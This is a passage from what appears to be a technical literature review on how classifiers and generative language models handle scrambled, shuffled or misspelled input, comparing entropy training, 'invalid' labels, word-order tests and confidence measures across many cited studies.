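An Ω_max of 32.8% is more likely to come from outputs that are almost even but always lean slightly towards the same label than from the model still recognising a third of the scrambled pairs. For example, the model might output (0.333, 0.334, 0.333) for every scrambled pair, where the middle value is the probability of "neutral". It would then always answer "neutral", like the hypothetical Model A, and have an Ω_max of about one third.

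Other behaviour could produce the same score, and an equally unsure model could get a very different one:

| Output for every scrambled pair | Entropy (nats) | Ω_max |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly even, always leaning towards the same label | 1.10 | about 33% |
| 0.97 for the same label every time | about 0.15 | about 33% |
| Exactly even, with ties broken at random | 1.10 | practically 100% |

Ω_max therefore shows only that the words hardly affect the chosen label any more, not that the model is unsure. If even a few percent of the pairs received more than one label across their 100 versions, Ω_max would probably rise noticeably above one third. The first row is the most plausible because the training rewarded entropy, but measuring average entropy on the scrambled test pairs would settle the question.

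Zero is the wrong target for Ω_max. To score zero, a model would have to miss the gold label in all 100 versions of every pair, which it could only do by using information about the gold label. Sinha and colleagues nevertheless see room for improvement because no model scored near zero.

### Training on shortened sentences

Feng and colleagues had already tried entropy training in 2018, on inputs with most of their words deleted. They fine-tuned each model to have high output entropy on the shortened inputs that had left its prediction unchanged, using a formula with the correct signs for this goal. Then they repeated the search for deletions that leave the prediction unchanged.

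After the fine-tuning, the search removed fewer words before it had to stop. On average, 2.2 words of an SNLI hypothesis remained, up from 1.5, and 5.0 words of a question about a paragraph, up from 2.3. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed. For the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the original model gave the right answer from the single word "did", with a confidence of 0.91. After the fine-tuning, the shortest version that worked was "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52.

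The improvement was smaller for NLI. In the dancing couple example, the shortened hypothesis changed from "dancing" to "two man dancing", and the model's confidence on it was still about 0.7. Crowd workers' accuracy on shortened entailment pairs rose only from 28% to 32%, compared with 32% to 52% for questions about paragraphs.

Feng and colleagues also trained models on inputs shortened at random to the same lengths, but this didn't increase the number of words left by the search. Training on random shuffles worked for Sinha and colleagues, but their test was easier because it used random shuffles like those in the training data. A comparable test would search for word orders that still make the entropy-trained RoBERTa highly confident.

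### Thresholds and an "invalid" label

Gupta and colleagues compared three ways to reject invalid input. The simplest is to reject any input on which an ordinary classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. The second applies the same threshold rule after entropy training, which should further lower confidence on invalid input. The third adds "invalid" as a fourth label and trains the classifier on altered examples with that label.

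To choose a threshold, they tried values from one third to 1 in steps of 0.001 on held-out training data. Of the values that lowered accuracy by at most three points, they picked the one that detected the most invalid inputs. The table shows accuracy on normal text, then the share of invalid inputs detected, both as percentages.

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with a threshold | 83.4 / 58.0 | 88.0 / 54.7 | 90.4 / 35.8 |
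| Entropy training with a threshold | 86.1 / 89.2 | 89.7 / 93.5 | 92.7 / 95.4 |
| "Invalid" label | 85.4 / 97.1 | 90.9 / 98.4 | 92.8 / 96.4 |

A threshold alone works poorly because the ordinary model is nearly as confident on invalid text as on normal text. On MNLI, the threshold missed 42% of the invalid inputs and still reduced accuracy by 3.9 points. The other two methods worked much better, but their training included all nine kinds of alteration used in the test.

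A threshold that rejects high-entropy outputs would also reject normal pairs on which human annotators disagree. Adding "invalid" as a fourth label avoids this problem, because a classifier can output something like (0.40, 0.35, 0.24, 0.01) for a difficult pair and give "invalid" a probability of 0.99 for a scrambled one. Low entropy on scrambled text is then the correct result, as it was for the grammar task CoLA.

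Al-Negheimish and colleagues used the same idea in their 2023 method, Forced Invalidation. They trained BERT on equal numbers of normal and scrambled examples, making the scrambled ones by rearranging single words or chunks of two or three words. On MNLI, the classifier applied the label "invalid" to 99% of pairs with individually shuffled words and about 95% of those with shuffled three-word chunks. It also recognised nearly all scrambled pairs in ANLI, although it had been trained only on MNLI.

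The classifier wrongly rejected 1.4% of the normal MNLI pairs. This rate is low, but if scrambled text is rare, most of the pairs it rejects can still be normal. Among 10,000 pairs of which 100 are scrambled, it would reject about 99 scrambled pairs and 135 normal ones.

### Transfer to other kinds of broken text

If the training taught a model what a meaningful sentence is, it should also help the model detect kinds of broken text it wasn't trained on. Gupta and colleagues tested this by training each classifier to label one kind of alteration "invalid". The table shows the percentage of invalid MNLI inputs that each classifier detected.

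| Trained on | Sorted | Shuffled | Half the tokens dropped | Half replaced at random | Machine-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 99.6 | 99.6 | 32.9 | 49.5 | 52.3 |
| Half the tokens dropped | 90.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 82.9 | 42.0 |
| Half replaced at random | 50.2 | 49.2 | 19.3 | 99.1 | 65.2 |
| Machine-generated | 25.5 | 21.3 | 58.6 | 76.6 | 98.6 |

A classifier trained on shuffled text detected sorted text almost perfectly but missed two thirds of the hypotheses with dropped tokens. Transfer from dropped tokens to shuffled text was much better. Dropping tokens leaves the rest in their original order, so a classifier probably has to learn subtler signs of damage to detect it, and many of those signs also appear in fully shuffled text.

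Shuffled examples also do little to help models detect unfamiliar but normal text. In *NoiER*, Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021) trained DistilBERT on three classification tasks and pushed its outputs towards equal probabilities for every class on altered training sentences. They then measured how well its confidence separated the task's own texts from texts of another kind, such as news headlines from tweets. The table gives AUROC in percent, where random guessing scores 50%.

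| Altered sentences in training | News headlines | Headlines, real or fake | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 60 | 42 |
| Words shuffled | 76 | 59 | 79 |
| Words replaced | 94 | 84 | 71 |
| Words deleted | 65 | 72 | 95 |

The first row comes from a separate evaluation, so small differences between it and the other rows mean little. Shuffling made no clear difference for headlines but helped with tweets. Jang and Lukasiewicz attribute this to length. The news headlines average about ten words, and they shuffled at most 60% of the words in each. The result can look almost normal, as in "HP tumble shares on news profit". The tweets average 42 words, and in those they could shuffle every word.

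Well-formed training examples may be more useful than scrambled ones for handling unfamiliar but well-formed text. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write examples from outside a classifier's task, so they didn't have to collect any. Across nine pairs of datasets, the method greatly reduced false alarms while accuracy on the original task stayed high. It could complement training on scrambled text, but it addresses a different problem.

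### How much damage should make a model unsure

If the gold label still counts as correct, the right average entropy for shuffled SNLI pairs is only about 0.33 nats, by the earlier estimate. Entropy training pushes the output towards 1.10 nats regardless of the words. Adding scrambled pairs with their gold labels to normal training would instead teach the model how much confidence the words alone support. This would be better for getting a best guess, while entropy training or an "invalid" label is better for catching broken input.

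When training on lightly damaged text, it is usually right to keep the original labels. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested classifiers on text with typing errors. In Portuguese, the errors reduced accuracy from 96.4% to 93.0%, and training on examples with errors and their original labels raised it to 94.6%. A confidence threshold that the researchers had calibrated on clean text also failed on text with errors.

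A system that handles both light and heavy scrambling needs a boundary between them. Al-Negheimish and colleagues labelled every rearrangement that differed from the original "invalid", even though people can easily understand some sentences with two chunks in the wrong order. A classifier trained this way might reject clumsy but understandable writing.

### Training on word order before the task

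Pham and colleagues tried to make RoBERTa rely more on word order, without teaching it to reject scrambled input in the final task. They first trained it to distinguish real sentences from copies with two random words swapped. It reached about 95% accuracy on held-out sentences. They then replaced the label layer and fine-tuned the model on each task as usual.

Their measure of word-order sensitivity is

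s = (100 − p) / 50

where p is the percentage of labels that stay correct after shuffling. On their balanced test sets, the score is 0 if shuffling changes nothing and 1 if accuracy falls to chance.

| Task | Sensitivity, ordinary training | Sensitivity, two-stage training | Change in accuracy on normal text (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 0.38 | 0.72 | +1.01 |
| MRPC | 0.32 | 0.54 | +0.06 |
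| SST-2 | 0.31 | 0.46 | −0.28 |
| QQP | 0.25 | 0.46 | +0.07 |
| QNLI | 0.18 | 0.35 | +0.14 |

Sensitivity rose by between about 50% and nearly 100%. Most of the accuracy gains, averaged over five training runs, are tiny. Even the one-percentage-point gain on RTE means only about three more correct answers among its 277 test examples.

The models still kept 64% to 82% of their labels after shuffling, so Al-Negheimish and colleagues consider the method unreliable. They tried a similar two-stage approach, training BERT to recognise shuffled Wikipedia sentences before it learned to answer questions about paragraphs. The final model gave the same answers to shuffled questions as before. Knowledge of word order from the first stage apparently doesn't always affect how a model solves its final task.

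### Better use of word order or a scrambling detector

A simple construction shows why success on scrambled text is weak evidence about normal text. Take an ordinary classifier with outputs q(y | x) and add a separate detector that estimates the probability d(x) that the text is scrambled. Then combine them:

p(y | x) = (1 − d(x)) q(y | x) + d(x) / 3

If q assigns probability 0.95 to a scrambled pair's top label and d is 0.98, the combined probability of that label is 0.35. On normal text, where d is close to zero, the output barely changes. This system would have high entropy on scrambled text and unchanged accuracy on normal text, but it would rely on word cues as much as the original classifier.

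Entropy training could produce something similar inside a single network. Pre-trained models easily learn to detect scrambling, with 95% accuracy even when only two words are swapped. The poor transfer from shuffled text to text with dropped tokens is also consistent with the network learning to detect only one kind of damage. If so, the network still relies on word cues, but its entropy on scrambled text is no longer a useful measure of that reliance.

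A better test uses grammatical sentences in which word order or structure determines the answer. Al-Negheimish and colleagues used HANS, the test set in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. In one group of examples, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, as in "The judge near the lawyer smiled", which contains "the lawyer smiled" but doesn't entail it. In another group, the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit within the premise, such as "the judge slept" in "If the judge slept, the lawyer left", which doesn't entail it either. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent.

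| HANS examples | Ordinary training | With "invalid" label |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken stretch, entailed | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| Unbroken stretch, not entailed | 0.6 | 38.1 |
| Grammatical unit, entailed | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Grammatical unit, not entailed | 2.7 | 11.5 |

If BERT had only learned to detect scrambling, these results would not have changed. Accuracy on the entailed examples hardly fell, so the model didn't just predict entailment less often for all examples. The training therefore seems to have changed how BERT handles some normal sentences. But it still got most of the non-entailed examples wrong, and Al-Negheimish and colleagues don't explain whether "invalid" counted as "not entailed". If it did, some of the gain could come from BERT labelling unusual sentences "invalid".

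The results are less clear for the HANS examples that test word order most directly, in which the hypothesis rearranges the premise's words. Accuracy improved on the non-entailed examples but fell on the entailed ones, so part of the change could be a general shift away from predicting entailment.

Pairs of questions with the same words but different answers would make a cleaner test. A conference poster by Al-Negheimish and colleagues gives the example of "Which do we have more, red balls or shiny and blue cubes?" and "Which do we have more, red cubes or shiny and blue balls?" A bag-of-words model can't tell these questions apart, and a scrambling detector wouldn't help because neither question is scrambled.

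Such examples could also serve as training data. *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction* targets NLI models' neglect of syntax and word order with small changes that alter a sentence's meaning. Learning to recognise scrambling wouldn't reduce the loss on these examples, because every sentence is well formed and the label depends on word order.

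## Generative language models given scrambled or corrupted text

Generative language models can often answer questions from text whose words are out of order, but little is known about how confident they are in those answers. Unlike the classifiers in earlier sections, which had to give every input one of a few labels, a generative model writes free text. Its output can include a note that the text is scrambled, a question about what the text means, or a repaired version followed by an answer. Researchers can also measure its confidence in several ways, which can give very different values for the same answer.

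### Three kinds of confidence

A generative model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the answer is a single letter or label, its probability is the closest equivalent of a classifier's confidence. For longer answers, the experimenter has to combine several probabilities. *Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) uses their geometric mean. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60 then give a confidence of 0.83, although the probability of the whole answer is only 0.56. A low value can also reflect uncertainty about the wording rather than the fact, since a model may spread probability across several ways of phrasing the same answer.

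A second measure of confidence is agreement among samples. The experimenter runs the same question several times with some randomness and counts how many answers match. If seven out of ten match, the confidence is 0.7. This measure is less sensitive to differences in wording, but each sample needs another run.

The third is stated confidence, a number the model writes when asked. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had models answer a question and then, in a separate step, rate their confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

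Refusals can also indicate uncertainty, but they are harder to count. *AbstentionBench* (2025) counts both "I don't know" and a reply that points out a problem with the question as abstaining. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) prompts a model again after it chooses "Unknown", either removing that option and insisting on an answer or asking whether the question was too hard or had no answer. A refusal rate on scrambled text would therefore depend partly on how the prompt presents the option to refuse.

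*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but often don't abstain on the unsolvable ones.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) compared two of these measures on the same questions. They tested five small open models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam with ten options per question. For token confidence, they had each model write one token and rescaled the probabilities of the valid answer letters to sum to 1. They then asked each model for its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.

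The table gives accuracy in percent and calibration error (ECE) in points.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7 | 49.7 | 78.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9 | 31.5 | 67.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4 | 19.2 | 60.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7 | 8.5 | 62.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5 | 12.5 | 70.7 |

Llama's average token confidence was at most about 31% (its accuracy plus its expected calibration error), while its stated confidence was above 80%. Across the five models, stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than accuracy and 25 to 60 points higher than token confidence.

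On easier tasks, including MNLI, neither measure was consistently better. The models also sometimes failed to state a number. With one prompt wording, Mistral gave a readable number for only 4.6% of MNLI pairs.

Zhao and colleagues found that part of the inflation arises when the model writes its confidence rating. In three-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models, they traced it to a small set of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, mostly in the middle and later layers. Adjusting ten of these components during the rating step reduced the ECE of stated confidence on a set of factual questions from 49 to 11 points for Qwen and from 57 to 2 for Llama. The models had already written their answers, so the adjustment changed only their stated confidence.

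A claim that a generative model is overconfident on scrambled text needs to specify how confidence was measured, because a model could output a stated confidence of 90% while its token probabilities are close to an even split.

### Shuffled facts in question answering

*Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas, 2024) tested whether models need word order to combine two facts. The first fact links A to B, the second links B to C, and the question requires the link from A to C. The models were LLaMA 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Flan-T5 XXL (11 billion). Each prompt began with three worked examples in normal word order. The researchers shuffled the words of the two facts but left the question intact.

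On QASC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, shuffling the facts barely changed the models' accuracy. The models scored 74% to 97% with the facts in normal order, but they already scored 43% to 79% without any facts. Flan-T5's training data also included QASC.

Bamboogle, whose questions the models could rarely answer from memory, is a better test. The table shows how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one, from 0 to 100. For the last two rows, the researchers replaced the names, numbers and dates that served as answers with gibberish.

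| Facts in the prompt | LLaMA 2 13B | Flan-T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 22 |
| Normal order | 74 | 96 |
| Shuffled | 63 | 77 |
| Gibberish answers, normal order | 49 | 97 |
| Gibberish answers, shuffled | 10 | 59 |

Shuffling lowered scores by 11 and 19 points here, which is not negligible, although Mehrafarin and colleagues again call the effect minimal. Still, the models kept most of the benefit of having the facts. If a question starts with "when" and the facts contain one date, a model can pick out the date in any word order. Gibberish answers lack cues like this, and with them shuffling lowered scores by 39 and 38 points.

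The models might also have restored the original order internally. To test this, the researchers gave them three examples of restored sentences and asked them to unscramble the facts. LLaMA 2 succeeded 10% of the time and Flan-T5 21%, mostly on short sentences such as "a stopwatch is used to measure time".

Full restoration is therefore an unlikely explanation for these models, but partial restoration is still possible because answering a question may require only one relation from the sentence. The models are also several generations old, so their low success rates are a poor guide to what current models can restore.

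### Shuffled reasoning

Newer models also tolerate shuffled words well on some tasks. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, three open models answered problems using their own written reasoning with its words shuffled, while the problem stayed in normal order. The table shows percent accuracy with the reasoning in normal order, then shuffled.

| Model | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science |
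|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0 / 77.7 | 55.9 / 0.3 | 58.1 / 48.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3 / 62.2 | 50.3 / 31.1 | 71.2 / 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7 / 89.7 | 63.5 / 27.2 | 78.8 / 69.7 |

The answer to each mathematics problem is a single whole number, which the reasoning usually contains, so the model only has to find it among the shuffled words. A program's parts must be in the right order, and accuracy on programming fell by 19 to 56 points.

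Accuracy on the mathematics problems didn't change when the researchers inserted a wrong answer three times as often as the right one, so the models weren't simply choosing the most frequent number. OLMo's tolerance for shuffling doesn't come from instruction training, since a version with only pre-training scored 78.3% on the shuffled mathematics problems.

For the results in the table, the prompt ended with the start of an answer, such as "Thus, the answer is", which stopped the models from solving the problem again. DeepSeek could solve 46% of the mathematics problems without being given any reasoning, but none when it had to answer immediately. The wording also left the models little room to object to the scrambled text, so the experiment can't show how often they would have objected.

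### The missing measurements

A short literature search found no study of models from 2025 or 2026 that measured the entropy of their answers or how often they abstain when the words of a prompt are permuted. The closest result is in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026), which compares how well Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B predict the next 30 tokens of ordinary text after normal and shuffled context. It measures perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to the tokens that follow. A model that is nearly certain of the wrong continuation has high perplexity but low entropy, so perplexity doesn't measure how confident the model is.

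The 2021 figures for fine-tuned classifiers can't establish how confident current generative models are on scrambled pairs, because the generative models differ in training, size and the responses available to them. They could be more or less confident than RoBERTa on the same pair.

### Internal effects of scrambling

Scrambling changes how language models represent a sentence. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared pairs of models from a pool of 16, ranging from BERT-style encoders to Llama, Qwen and Mistral. For each model, they measured the distance between its internal vectors for every pair of sentences, then calculated how well the two models' distances correlated.

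The correlation was 0.47 when both models received normal sentences, 0.44 when one received paraphrases instead, and 0.22 when one received the sentences with their words scrambled. Scrambling the words therefore changed the vectors much more than paraphrasing did.

Only one model in each pair received the scrambled text, so the drop doesn't show that models represent scrambled text differently. In a separate test, both models received the same lists of words without sentence structure, and the correlation was 0.38.

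In the first layer, scrambled sentences gave nearly the same correlation as normal ones. The difference grew through the middle layers, which suggests that the early layers mostly represent which words are present. But swaps such as changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president" hardly affected the correlation, so the vectors didn't reflect every change of meaning.

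These results suggest that the models have internal information that could help them detect scrambling. They don't show whether this information affects confidence, because Wu and Khosla didn't measure the models' answers.

### Misspelled prompts and their repair

In some studies, "scrambled" text has scrambled letters rather than scrambled words, and letters are much easier to put back in order. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) studied words whose first and last letters stay in place while the others move. Of about 1.09 million distinct words in a large British corpus, only 1,372 become indistinguishable from another word, as "form" and "from" do. With the rest of the sentence intact, BERT ranked the right word first 96.6% of the time.

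Yadav and colleagues measured generative models' confidence on corrupted prompts. They swapped letters, replaced letters with ones from neighbouring keys, inserted extra letters and deleted whole words, but didn't rearrange words. They compared autoregressive models such as LLaMA, which write from left to right, with diffusion models such as LLaDA, which start with a row of blanks and first fill in the positions where they are most confident.

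In the main results, which are for school-level mathematics problems, swapping letters reduced LLaDA's accuracy from 56.0% to 37.3% but its average confidence only from 98.8% to 98.2%. A simple classifier could identify prompts with errors almost perfectly from LLaDA's internal vectors, so this information was available inside the model but had almost no effect on its confidence.

The researchers then tested whether the models could repair the prompts. When a model had given a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence, they asked it to rewrite the problem without errors and then solve the new version. The first three rows of the table cover these confident errors, and the other rows cover all wrong or all correct answers. All figures are percentages.

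| | LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | LLaMA-3-8B (autoregressive) |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers recovered in the rewritten problem | 73.8 | 68.7 |
| Correct after rewriting | 23.3 | 22.6 |
| Same wrong answer after rewriting | 27.2 | 26.9 |
| Average confidence, wrong answers | 98.3 | 88.7 |
| Average confidence, correct answers | 98.6 | 90.1 |
| Wrong answers with confidence of at least 95% | 100 | 2 |

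The two models repaired the prompts about equally well. Yadav and colleagues conclude that only the autoregressive model's confidence reflects whether a prompt needed repair.

Their other results make this conclusion doubtful. LLaMA's confidence was above 95% for 2.4% of its errors on clean prompts and 2.2% of its errors on misspelled ones. Its low share of very confident errors therefore seems to be normal for LLaMA rather than a response to the misspellings. Yadav and colleagues attribute most of the difference between LLaDA and LLaMA to the scale of their confidence scores, since temperature scaling reduced LLaDA's share from 99.2% to 0.4% without changing how it ranked its answers.

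A fairer comparison is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, measured by AUROC (0.5 is chance).

| Model | Type | Clean prompts | Misspelled prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Autoregressive | 0.741 | 0.628 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Autoregressive | 0.624 | 0.612 |
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 0.664 | 0.575 |
| DREAM-7B | Diffusion | 0.565 | 0.540 |

The autoregressive models' confidence was, on average, more informative on both clean and misspelled prompts. Their lead was 0.068 on clean prompts and 0.063 on misspelled ones, so the misspellings didn't widen the gap.

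Swapping letters can also swap digits and change the correct answer. On the 46% of prompts that kept all their numbers, LLaDA's AUROC was even lower, at 0.550, so changed numbers don't explain why its confidence was uninformative.

Agreement among samples was a much better measure of uncertainty than token probabilities. Comparing LLaDA's answer with one extra sample raised the AUROC on the misspelled prompts from 0.575 to 0.711, and using ten extra samples raised it to 0.842. Repeated runs revealed uncertainty that a single output did not show, as they did with the confident classifiers that changed their labels between shuffles.

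### Conflicting video, sound and text

Models that take several kinds of input can also remain confident when the evidence is unreliable. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) asked ten models about an object or event, such as a barking dog, presented in a video, a sound recording and a text. They then replaced one, two or all three inputs with material about something else. The replacements were themselves meaningful, so the benchmark tests how models handle conflicting evidence rather than scrambled input.

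Each question had four possible answers and an option to abstain. When all three inputs had been replaced, human annotators judged abstaining correct in about 98% of cases. High confidence in abstaining can then be appropriate.

The table shows accuracy and average confidence, in percent, for four models that answered without written reasoning. Gemini's confidence is on a different scale, so only changes within a row are comparable.

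| Model | No inputs replaced | Two replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 96.5 / 99.7 | 70.5 / 98.5 | 60.0 / 96.9 |
| Uni-MoE-2 | 88.6 / 91.8 | 63.4 / 79.0 | 43.5 / 68.1 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 91.0 / 93.2 | 68.2 / 83.1 | 16.1 / 72.8 |
| Phi-4 | 85.5 / 91.7 | 57.1 / 80.2 | 19.6 / 72.4 |

Confidence fell as the researchers replaced more inputs, but much more slowly than accuracy. Asking the models to reason step by step made this mismatch worse. Average confidence was then close to 100% for six of the eight models with confidence data, however many inputs had been replaced.

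The option to abstain helped only partly. With all inputs replaced, no model abstained more than 82% of the time. Gemini 2.0 came closest with 81%, but step-by-step reasoning reduced this to 51%. Gemini 2.0 also abstained in 44% of cases with two inputs replaced, whereas the annotators almost never did. This may be defensible, since the three inputs could then show three different things.

### Familiar templates with the wrong words

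*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes models that rely on a familiar grammatical pattern and partly ignore what the words mean, the reverse of the bag-of-words shortcut. The paper calls a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb, a syntactic template. In its opening example, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same template.

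To study this, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in. Each kind of fact had its own template. The templates used neutral wording, such as one thing having "a fundamental association with" another, which should have suited any kind of fact.

They then tested the models with the familiar template and with a template for another kind of fact. The table gives accuracy in percent for the smallest and largest models, with the familiar template first.

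| Wording of the prompt | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93 / 42 | 94 / 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 / 40 | 93 / 42 |
| Antonyms | 90 / 41 | 93 / 56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 24 / 25 | 13 / 24 |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 53 / 44 | 84 / 50 |

Replacing key words with antonyms hardly affected accuracy when the template was familiar, even though the replacements changed or destroyed the meaning. Using the wrong template roughly halved accuracy, even with normal wording. The models had therefore learned to connect each kind of fact with a particular phrasing.

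However, the grammatical template alone wasn't enough. Accuracy fell to between 13% and 24% when random words filled it, so the "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" example isn't typical. The antonym prompts may also have worked partly because they kept some familiar words. For instance, "Where is Paris undefined?" changes only the last word of the original question.

The evidence for models without this special training is weaker. Shaib and colleagues changed the wording of the instructions for e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with explanations. OLMo-2-7B scored 61% with synonyms in a familiar template and 33% with random words, which is chance for three labels. GPT-4o did better with random words (89%) than with synonyms (44%). It may have recognised the task from the sentence pair. Shaib and colleagues also couldn't confirm that its training data included these templates.
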